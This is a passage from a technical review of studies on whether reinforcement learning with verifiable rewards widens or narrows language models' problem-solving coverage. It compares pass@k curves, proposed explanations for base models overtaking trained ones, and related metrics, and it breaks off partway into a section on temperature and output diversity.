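For maths, Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Another group had already trained a version of each with RLVR, rewarding only a correct final answer. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models that do especially well on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

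Both versions of a model received the same prompt, without worked examples. The temperature was 0.6 and the top-p was 0.95, so at each step the model chose among the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Yue and colleagues usually drew 128 to 1,024 samples per problem. The largest k equaled the number of samples, so the last point on each curve is the share of problems that the model solved at least once. On AIME, solving one more problem by luck raises that share by 3 percentage points.

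With enough attempts, the base models overtook the RLVR-trained models on all six sets of maths problems. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the RLVR-trained model led by nearly 30 points with one attempt, but the base model eventually overtook it.

The pattern was similar for programming and for maths problems that include images. In those tests the starting models had already had some post-training, because RLVR tends to be unstable on raw base models for these tasks. The reversal therefore isn't just a difference between raw base models and models that can follow instructions.

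The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a run of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems the model almost always solved and the number it never solved.

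### Coverage over the course of training

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and kept another 821 for testing. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
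| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the drop in pass@256 came late in training. On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by about 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Over those 300 steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose by 16 points, so the model was largely learning the training set. Stopping at 150 steps would have kept most of the gain in pass@1 and nearly all of the original pass@256.

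A comparison of six RLVR algorithms also suggests that the loss can be small. On the test problems, the trained models' pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, an easier set, all six scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256. These results conflict with the paper's broader statement that base models consistently score higher at large k, though larger differences might appear with more attempts.

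Repeated sampling can also solve many more problems than a single attempt. The best of the six trained models solved 28% of the test problems on the first try, while the base model solved 69% within 256 attempts. RLVR had made many of those solutions more likely, but the trained models were still far from producing them reliably.

### Temperature, perplexity and distillation

Raising the trained model's temperature, which makes its word choices more random, apparently recovers only some of the lost coverage. RLVR lowers entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model at a temperature of 0.6. On one set of problems, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly,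 but the base model stayed ahead.

The claim that the base model already contains the trained model's solutions rests partly on perplexity, which is defined as

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))),

where x is the problem, y_t is the answer's token number t, and T here is the number of tokens. A low value means that the model finds the text likely. Yue and colleagues had the base model score 16 of the trained model's answers to each of two AIME problems. The values fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so these were the kind of answers it tends to give. Two problems are very few, however, and the lists of solved problems are better evidence.

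Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, had higher pass@k than its base model at every k plotted, while the RLVR version of the same base model did not. A teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never find, whereas ordinary RLVR uses only the student's own attempts. The two models also differed in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the method, but it does show that some post-training can raise both pass@1 and coverage.

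### Lucky guesses

A base model that makes many varied guesses will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inflates the base model's pass@k. The paper proposes CoT-pass@k, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer. It is calculated like pass@k, except that a sample counts only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Suppose 10 of 1,000 samples have the right answer, but only 2 of those also have correct reasoning. Then pass@100 is about 65% and CoT-pass@100 is about 19%.

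Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, using up to 1,024 samples. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-pass@k at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they came out after the base model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised the solutions. The difference was less clear on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too unlike the maths problems in DAPO's training.

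Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge the reasoning, because checking so many long solutions by hand would have been impractical. The model judged each solution several times, and they checked some of its verdicts by hand. But the model could make the same mistake each time. Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be complete, so a base model that skips steps could fail even if its method works.

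They also give a theoretical reason why rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to each problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

Let s be the share of samples with correct reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β. In a large group, the average advantage is

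- (1 − s)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning,
- −s(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning.

The first average is positive and the second negative, so training favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. If s = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, they are about 1.46 and −0.36. This explains why reasoning should improve on training problems where some answers succeed and others fail. It doesn't guarantee that a rare correct solution to another problem survives. Wen and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that the theory doesn't ensure generalisation.

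Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that correct answers might be guesses, and checked some solutions by hand. Among grade-school problems that a model solved in under 5% of samples, the base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution on 24 of 25, and the trained model on 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without working. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems. Five had a correctly reasoned solution, one did not, and one was ambiguous. The trained model solved six and had correctly reasoned solutions for four.

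These numbers are too small for a close comparison, and the checks may have been too lenient. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then uses 805 where the correct figure is 905. The two errors cancel in a subtraction, so the final answer of 73 is right. The method is valid, so the answer isn't a blind guess, but a strict judge would reject the solution.

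Programming results are better evidence, because code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the reversal there too, so guessing can't explain all of it. But Wen and colleagues cite conflicting results from the 2025 report on a model called AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers found improvements in pass@k up to k = 1,024 and a persistent lead on a programming benchmark.

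Whether a lucky answer should count depends on what the user needs. If the user wants a number and can check it, a correct guess is as good as a derivation. If the output is a proof or a plan, the steps have to be right, so CoT-pass@k is a more relevant measure.

### Thirty possible answers

Guessing has the largest effect when there are few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* includes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers between them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model, solved every problem at least once in 8,192 samples. Picking at random from the 30 answers gives a 95% chance of hitting the right one within 89 tries, so the perfect score is almost no evidence that the model can solve the problems.

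The paper proposes a stricter measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. Pass@k is a weighted average of it:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

As k grows, pass@k puts nearly all its weight on very small values of τ, so it increasingly depends on problems the model hardly ever solves. On a version of the probability problems that differed from the training examples, the starting model had a much higher pass@k than the RLVR models at large k. Its Cover@τ was strong for τ below 0.01 but dropped sharply by τ = 0.025.

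Across five kinds of maths problem, the starting model got at least 80% of its samples right on only 1% of problems, while the RLVR models did so on 12% to 23%. This is a large improvement for someone who needs a dependable assistant.

Filtering doesn't require the model to be highly reliable, though. Cover@0.01 is more useful than Cover@0.8 to a user who can draw and check 300 samples, provided that the rare successes aren't guesses.

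### Other subjects and larger models

Most of the early evidence came from maths and programming, which Qwen models had seen a lot of before RLVR. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Guru-7B and Guru-32B from Qwen2.5 base models on a wider mixture. Their dataset, Guru, has 92,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic, simulation and table reading.

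On AIME 2024, Guru-7B's base model caught up with it at 64 attempts, while Guru-32B stayed ahead of its base model throughout. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, both trained models solved more problems than their base models when many attempts were allowed. Guru-7B levelled off at about 32 attempts, but Guru-32B was still improving at the largest number tested.

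Cheng and colleagues suggest that these puzzles were rare in pre-training, so models had more to learn from RLVR. Their transfer experiments fit this explanation, since training on other subjects improved performance in maths, code and science, but performance on logic puzzles improved substantially only when the training included logic. Zebra puzzles also follow a fixed pattern, and the training data contained puzzles of the same type, so a model could learn one procedure and use it on all of them. The gain in coverage is real, but it may not extend to tasks that have no such procedure.

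They also suggest that a stronger base model may find new solutions more easily during training. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Guru-32B and DAPO-32B were both trained from Qwen2.5-32B, and that base model caught up with DAPO-32B on the same AIME problems. The two trained models learned from different data, and the studies used different sampling settings and possibly different ranges of k. The base model could still overtake Guru-32B at a larger k than was tested.

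Sampling settings affect the result. Cheng and colleagues normally used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7, which discards the least likely 30% of the probability at each step. When they raised the temperature or the top-p, pass@k at large k improved. The crossover point therefore depends on the trained model, the tasks and the sampling settings, and a value measured for one combination may not hold for another.

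### Longer training and help from a teacher

Another objection is that the early RLVR runs were too short or too narrow to discover anything new. Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for much longer in *ProRL* (2025). Cheng and colleagues report that the resulting model found strategies that the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling, especially on tasks where the base model had been weak. Wen and colleagues say that *ProRL* also acknowledges a loss in pass@k. Both accounts can be true if prolonged training extended coverage on some tasks and reduced it on others.

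More training steps alone don't produce this benefit. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling as training went on. They used a single set of 2,000 maths problems, so the model had few new kinds of problem to learn from. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, focus on problems that the model never solves during training. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, all the rewards equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. To address this, Cai and colleagues sample each problem up to 256 times and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. A teacher then supplies worked solutions for ten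 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it fails to solve in 256. The model trains on these solutions and then continues with ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. They run this process three times.

Averaged over five models and three sets of maths problems, this curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points relative to the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely between models, with a drop of about 15 points for Llama 3.1 8B and a gain of about 14 for Qwen3-8B.

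The curriculum includes a teacher, so its results don't show that RLVR can widen coverage by itself. The curriculum may provide some of the benefit of distillation with only about sixty worked solutions in total. Training on the teacher's solutions without later RLVR would help separate the effect of the solutions from that of RLVR.

Some of the starting scores are also strangely low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B got 20% on MATH500 with one attempt, while Althoubi measured 84% for a model of the same name with reasoning switched off. Cai and colleagues also report 0% on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge AIME solutions. Unfinished or badly formatted answers could explain these scores. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish answers in the expected format.

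The counts are also inconsistent. Cai and colleagues say that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially failed to solve 86 of the test problems in 256 attempts, but their percentages imply 53. Pass@256 rose or stayed level in all fifteen combinations of model and test, so the direction of the result may still be right, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

### Agents that search for information

In all these tests, the model answers without outside help. An agent can act, see the result and decide what to do next, which may give reinforcement learning more to improve. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by measuring PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds with up to T rounds of interaction per attempt.

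The second limit matters because some questions require a search that depends on the result of an earlier one. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to search for the film to get the director's name, then search for the director. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts won't provide the second step.

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that required searching a small collection of paragraphs. They then tested the starting and trained models on 100 new questions that needed two connected searches, with up to five rounds per attempt. With one attempt, the starting model scored 36.3% and the trained model 33.5%. The trained model overtook the starting model at about four attempts, and by 64 attempts it had solved 81 questions, compared with 77 for the starting model. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

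The difference is only a few questions. The trained model solved five that the starting model never did, and the starting model solved one that the trained model never did. If each of the six were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. As a check, Zhai and colleagues tested both models on 100 maths problems, a subject outside the training. Each model solved three problems that the other didn't, which gives some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

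A second set of 100 questions, which needed two separate searches, also had five gains and one loss. Together the two sets have ten gains and two losses, a split that chance would produce about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that training increased coverage, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger statement that the newly solved questions lay beyond the starting model at any number of attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a question on each attempt would still fail 64 times in a row 27% of the time.

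The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is clearer. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 of the connected-search questions. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine that this copy missed and missed only one that the copy solved. In this experiment, supervised fine-tuning also reduced the variety of the model's searches, while reinforcement learning did not. In 64 attempts, the starting model tried an average of 40.1 different search sequences, compared with 14.7 for the fine-tuned copy and 45.5 for the reinforcement-trained model.

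Both the starting model and the reinforcement-trained model gained little from more than two rounds, so training didn't teach longer chains of searches. The questions were also much simpler than most work people would give an agent. On a task with dozens of steps, each of which could fail, making each step more reliable could raise the overall success rate by far more than it does here, but none of these experiments tests that.

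### Open models and frontier models

The studies differ in model, task and number of attempts, as the table shows. "Starting model" means the version before RLVR, whether or not it had earlier post-training.

| Study | Parameters | Task | Largest k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | Maths, code and image problems | Typically 128 to 1,024 | Starting model overtakes |
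| Yue and colleagues, six algorithms | 7 billion | 821 competition maths problems | 256 | Trained models 67.0% to 69.7%, starting model 69.1% |
| Wen and colleagues | 32 billion | AIME 2024 and 2025, correct reasoning required | 1,024 | Trained model ahead at every k |
| *Beyond Pass@k* | 7 billion | Probability problems with 30 possible answers | 8,192 | Starting model solves every problem |
| Cheng and colleagues | 7 and 32 billion | AIME 2024 | At least 64 | Curves cross at 64 for the smaller model, never for the larger |
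| Cheng and colleagues | 7 and 32 billion | Zebra puzzles | At least 32 | Trained models ahead |
| Cai and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 | 256 | Mean change of −0.5 points with ordinary RLVR, +9.8 with the curriculum |
| Zhai and colleagues | 7 billion | Questions needing two connected searches | 64 | Trained model 81 of 100, starting model 77 |

Base models overtake several RLVR models when many attempts are allowed, but this doesn't always happen. The evidence is strongest for maths models trained on a narrow set of problems. The results that favour the trained model mostly involve a stricter standard of reasoning, tasks that the base model had rarely seen, or help from a teacher.

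Every model in the table is openly available, and none has more than 32 billion parameters. Nearly all of them come from the Qwen family or build on it, so the studies are only partly independent. Wen and colleagues attribute the focus on smaller models to the cost of RLVR. Testing a commercial frontier model the same way would also require the version from before reinforcement learning, which developers seldom release. For example, Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath can't settle the question, because no such version is available for comparison.

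The result for a frontier model is hard to predict from these experiments. Such a model may have trained on a far wider range of problems, which should help coverage if Cheng and colleagues are right about unfamiliar tasks. It may also have trained for much longer, and longer training on the same problems reduced coverage in the one experiment here that tracked it step by step.

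## What causes the reversal between few and many attempts?

Training can make a model more likely to solve a task on its first attempt but less likely to solve it within a hundred attempts, because it changes how often the model uses each of its strategies. Suppose a model has two strategies. Strategy A always solves 80% of tasks, strategy B always solves the other 20%, and each fails on the other's tasks. The base model picks either strategy with equal probability on every attempt, so each attempt has a 50% chance of solving any given task. Training then rewards successes until the model uses A 99% of the time.

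| Attempts | Base model (50% A) | Halfway through training (75% A) | After training (99% A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 90.3% | 80.6% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 93.4% | 80.8% |
| 50 | 100% (rounded) | 100% (rounded) | 87.9% |

The base model overtakes the fully trained model at the third attempt. The trained model needs 47 attempts to match the base model's result with three. If training had stopped at 75% A, the base model would have overtaken the trained model only at the fourth attempt, and by very little.

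A model that used B only on the tasks that need it would solve every task on the first attempt, so the example does not explain why training would suppress B instead of teaching the model when to use it. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for RLVR, where base models often, though not always, overtake their trained versions as the number of attempts grows.

### Rare successes that never earn a reward

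Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss to missing evidence. GRPO draws a group of G samples for each training problem. If one sample succeeds with probability p, the whole group fails with probability

(1 − p)^G.

When a correct solution has probability p = 0.01 and each group has G = 8 attempts, all eight fail 92.3% of the time, so only about one group in 13 contains a success. The model learns nothing from an all-wrong group. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the same weights, which may make the rare solution even rarer, and it may have almost vanished by the time it is first rewarded.

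In Zhou's account, the reversal depends on training with a small number of samples. If training could use the exact average reward on each problem, the KL-regularised optimum from the section on output diversity would make correct solutions more likely on every problem where p is above zero.

Zhou tested the account by training Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths with a safeguard called per-problem base anchoring, which draws eight samples from the unchanged base model for each training problem. If any sample is correct, the model trains on that problem with ordinary GRPO. If all eight are wrong, the procedure drops that problem's reward and instead penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities.

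Averaged over three training runs, ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% and lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 68.3%. With anchoring, pass@1 reached 29.0% and pass@256 reached 73.0%. From a separate set of 3,000 problems, Zhou examined the ones that the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of samples. Ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 on these by 39 percentage points, while anchoring raised it by about 2.

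These results show that the losses fall mostly on problems with rare solutions, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed cause. The 3,000 problems were not in the training data, so all-wrong groups on them can't have caused the losses. The explanation holds only if similar training problems went unrewarded and the damage spread to the 3,000. When Zhou removed the problems that anchoring would protect, the loss shrank from 39 points to 12. This also fits the explanation poorly, because removing those problems should have made little difference if they had produced only all-wrong groups. Training on them probably did some of the harm directly, though this was a single run and the remaining problems may have mattered too.

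Zhou also reports that ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 problems with rare solutions but only 201 problems of all kinds, which is impossible if both counts cover the same set.

A group can contain some successes and still miss a rare method. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. If a sample is correct with probability p, and correct by one particular rare method with probability r, then a group of N samples includes both right and wrong answers, but no use of the rare method, with probability

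(1 − r)^N − (p − r)^N − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers but none from the rare method is 49% for a group of 2, 92% for 8, 72% for 32 and under 1% for 500. Groups of 2 often contain only right or only wrong answers, and the model learns nothing from those. Very large groups usually include the rare method. Medium-sized groups do the most damage because the model usually learns from them when their only correct answers come from the common method.

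The experiments by Plyusov and colleagues partly match this. On AIME 2025, training with groups of eight gave a higher pass@1 than groups of two but a lower pass@256. Giving less weight to problems that the model mostly solves raised pass@256 to about the level reached with groups of 32. Across several maths tests, this reweighting raised average pass@256 for Qwen2.5-7B from 64.1% to 70.3%. But the model also learns less overall with groups of two, and the reweighting works by reducing training on solved problems, so both results would make sense even if missing evidence played no part.

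### Training on problems the model can already solve

In the second account, pass@k has little left to gain once a single attempt has a modest chance of success. Raising p by a small amount raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 256, the multiplier is about 198 at p = 0.001 and 0.0005 at p = 0.05. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that one success in a group of eight is enough to put a problem's pass@256 close to its maximum. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it still concentrates the model's probability on the solutions it samples most.

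One success in eight attempts doesn't prove that p is near one in eight, but the conclusion still holds reasonably well. If p followed the very uneven Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution from the earlier section on independent samples, problems with one success in eight would have an average pass@256 of about 98%.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the same maths problems. By the end, the model answered 64% of the problems correctly in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In the run by Yue and colleagues, most of the loss also came late. Similarly, in one of Zhou's controls, stopping after 300 of the 1,000 steps gave the same pass@1 as the full run, but the loss on problems with rare solutions was 16 points instead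 of 39.

To test whether solved problems cause the damage, Yuan and colleagues used a version of RLVR that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones, and skipped every problem on which at least six of the eight samples were correct. Pass@256 rose from 73.7% to 77.2% on one test and from 77.9% to 80.8% on the other, close to the base model's 78.5% and 80.9%. Pass@1 fell by 0.6 points on the first test and 3.9 on the second. The rise in pass@256 is good evidence that training on problems the model usually solves contributes to the loss.

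In another of their experiments, training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. But the result might come from the balance of reward and penalty rather than the difficulty of the problems. The method scores a wrong answer as −1 without comparing it to the rest of the group, so an all-wrong group pushes the model away from its errors, while an all-correct group only strengthens answers it already gives.

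### A shared mix of strategies

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, turns the situation in the opening example into a theorem. A model has a fixed set of strategies and uses the same mix of them on every task. Let f_j be the average success of strategy j over all tasks, and w₀(j) the share of attempts on which the base model uses it. After an amount of training t, its share is

w(j) = w₀(j) exp(t f_j) / Z,

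where Z makes the shares sum to 1. This has the same form as the KL-regularised optimum, with a strategy's average over all tasks in place of the reward for one answer. In the example, f is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so training multiplies the ratio of A to B by exp(0.6t), and A reaches 99% when t is about 7.7.

The theorem assumes that each strategy can solve some tasks that no other strategy can. Every change in the mix that raises pass@1 then lowers the success rate on at least one task. This happens because the shares sum to 1, so giving more to one strategy takes some from another, which lowers the success rate on the tasks that only the other strategy can solve.

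Liu also gives a more general, exact condition. A gain without any loss is impossible if and only if we can give every task a positive weight such that all strategies have the same weighted total of successes. In the example, the totals are equal if each of B's tasks has four times the weight of each of A's.

A loss on some tasks doesn't guarantee that the average pass@k curves will cross. When k is large, average pass@k depends almost entirely on the tasks with the lowest p. Liu therefore adds a second condition, that every strategy able to solve the base model's hardest tasks has an average success rate, f, below the base model's pass@1. Training then reduces the shares of all these strategies, which makes the hardest tasks harder still, so the base model must overtake the trained model at some k. The example meets this condition because B's tasks are tied for hardest and only B solves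 them, with an average success rate of 20% against the base model's 50%.

Without the second condition, the trained model can do worse on some tasks and still solve more overall when given many attempts. Suppose A always solves 60% of tasks and solves another 20% one time in ten, while B alone solves the last 20%. If training raises A's share of attempts from 50% to 80%, the trained model leads for up to three attempts, trails from four to eight, and leads again from nine onwards, because only A can solve the hardest tasks. If A's share rises only to 60%, the trained model leads for any number of attempts, even though it does worse on B's tasks.

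Liu reports conflicting results from simulations of cases like this. The main text reports no crossovers in 400 cases, but the appendix gives a rate of 15%. Neither result contradicts the theorem, because breaking the second condition removes the guarantee of a crossover but doesn't rule one out.

If the first condition fails as well, training may have no cost at all. The simplest case is a strategy that is at least as good as the others on every task, so that using it more often never hurts. It can also happen when each strategy is the best at something:

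| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Task 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Task 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A model that uses strategy 1 for 60% of attempts and strategy 2 for nearly all the rest solves the three tasks about 96%, 94% and 50% of the time. Using only strategy 3 changes these rates to 96%, 96% and 100%. Each strategy is best for some task, but strategy 3 works well enough on all three tasks to replace the other two.

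The paper's subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", is therefore too broad. Under the first condition, every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k on some task. Average pass@k is guaranteed to eventually fall below the base model's only if the second condition also holds. Both conclusions also depend on the assumption that the model can't improve a strategy, learn a new one or choose between strategies after reading the task. Real models may do all three.

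There is little evidence about whether real models meet the conditions. Liu trained no models and compared the theory with only one published set of curves, Zhou's. In those curves, anchoring raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's. Liu interprets this to mean that the disadvantage of anchoring appears only beyond 256 attempts, which is possible, but nobody has drawn enough samples to check.

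The appendix also contradicts the first condition. It assumes that every strategy has some chance of success on every task, while the condition says that some strategies have no chance on certain tasks. Liu's alternative version of the condition avoids the problem by giving those strategies a small chance on those tasks.

Liu and Zhou disagree about whether the reversal requires missing evidence. In the opening example, a large group of samples on any task would contain many successes, but the model would still shift towards A because A works on more tasks. According to Liu, sharing one mix across tasks is enough to cause the loss. Sharing is also necessary in Liu's model, because no task would become harder if each had its own mix and training used exact averages.

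### Coverage lost during supervised fine-tuning

The same pattern can appear before any reinforcement learning. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on worked solutions to maths problems for ten passes. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 tended to peak much earlier. By the end, Gemma's samples for each problem had largely converged on a single line of reasoning, so the success rate on each problem had moved towards 0 or 1, depending on whether that reasoning was right.

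Dang and colleagues prove that this spread limits coverage. If m is the average of p over all problems, then for k of at least 2,

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − m)² + Var(p)]^(k/2).

Suppose every problem starts with p = 0.5, so that pass@4 is 93.8%. If fine-tuning raises the average p to 0.6 but increases its variance across problems from 0 to 0.2, pass@4 can be at most 87.0%.

Supervised fine-tuning involves no rewards or groups of samples, so missing evidence in Zhou's sense can't explain this loss. Dang and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model that trains for too long on the same examples becomes overconfident on new ones. This is close to the overtraining account, but without the rewards. But when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a broader set of maths, science and coding solutions, pass@16 and pass@32 still rose, though more slowly.

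Reinforcement learning may not undo the damage. An earlier version of the work, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, reports that pass@k did not recover with later reinforcement learning. Dang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with several equally good strategies and no KL penalty, reinforcement learning eventually settles on one strategy. The model happens to sample one strategy more often, and the reward makes that strategy more likely, so the model samples it even more often.

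An experiment that starts from an already fine-tuned model could therefore miss part of the loss. But some fine-tuning leaves a model with better coverage than its base. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) trained several copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested each with up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 new problems. All four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while the one trained with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. This is consistent with the earlier results, because Dang and colleagues mainly compared late stages of fine-tuning with early ones, and a model can decline from its peak without falling below its base.

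### Which problems a trained model loses

Yang also compared trained models with their starting models problem by problem, which provides the best available evidence for choosing between the accounts. Some apparent reversals had other causes. Of nine public models tested with ordinary limits on response length, only one showed a statistically significant crossover, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Response limits can hide or create a crossover because the starting model tends to write longer answers and so reaches the limit more often. With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models showed clear crossovers between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss in up to 128 attempts.

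In the two smaller models, problems that were equally difficult before training had very different outcomes afterward. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. Splitting the attempts into halves gave the same pattern, so this wasn't sampling noise.

Hard problems became easier on average after training. The trained model did worse over many attempts because it settled on a single wrong answer for each of 2% to 3% of the previously solved problems. It still failed on most of these when Yang gave it the start of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long.

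These findings count against any account in which training simply makes hard problems harder. Zhou's simplified model is one such account, because training drives the success rate to zero on every problem below a threshold. The findings better fit an account in which problems share a mix of strategies, since two equally hard problems may need different strategies. But training could also affect the two problems differently by chance, if it happened to reward a method that works on only one of them.

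The accounts differ more clearly in what should prevent the losses:

| Account | Problems most at risk | What should reduce the loss | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Those whose solutions rarely appear in a training group | Much larger groups | The same losses with groups of several hundred samples |
| Overtraining | Those with rare solutions, late in training | Stopping early or skipping solved problems | Losses that are just as large while pass@1 is still rising fast |
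| Shared strategies | Those that need a strategy with low average success | Accepting a lower pass@1 | A gain in pass@1 with no loss on any problem |

Most published experiments use groups that are too small for the first test. Yang used groups of 4, 8 and 16, and the crossover came at about the same point for each. For a problem with p = 1/200, groups of these sizes contain no success 98%, 96% and 92% of the time, so the missing-evidence account predicts little difference between them.

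Another test would be to repeat the training with different random samples. The runs should lose somewhat different problems if chance determines which rare solutions earn a reward, but much the same problems if the model is abandoning strategies with low average success. Zhou's three runs lost 620, 652 and 690 problems with rare solutions, but the paper doesn't report how many were the same.

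## Can the missing diversity be recovered?

Post-training often makes a solution rarer without removing it, so the solution may be recoverable. Users can change the temperature or the prompt, and developers can change the training. These changes help with filtering only if they make correct solutions more likely on tasks where the model seldom finds one, and more varied wording alone rarely does that.

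### Why a higher temperature adds errors before variety

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 repeatedly outputs Valparaíso when asked to name a random city. They studied 14 models to find out why raising the temperature does so little to fix this kind of repetition.

They define a model's validity as the total probability it gives to acceptable outputs. Its diversity is

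exp(H)/|V|,

where |V| is the number of valid outputs and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities after removing the invalid outputs and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. If a model chooses equally among 4 of 10 valid outputs, exp(H) is 4 and the diversity is 0.4.

Here is an invented example for a single word. At temperature 1, the model assigns one valid word a probability of 98% and nine other valid words 0.1% each. The remaining 1.1% is spread evenly over 11,000 invalid words. The last column gives the chance that an output with twenty such word choices contains no invalid word.

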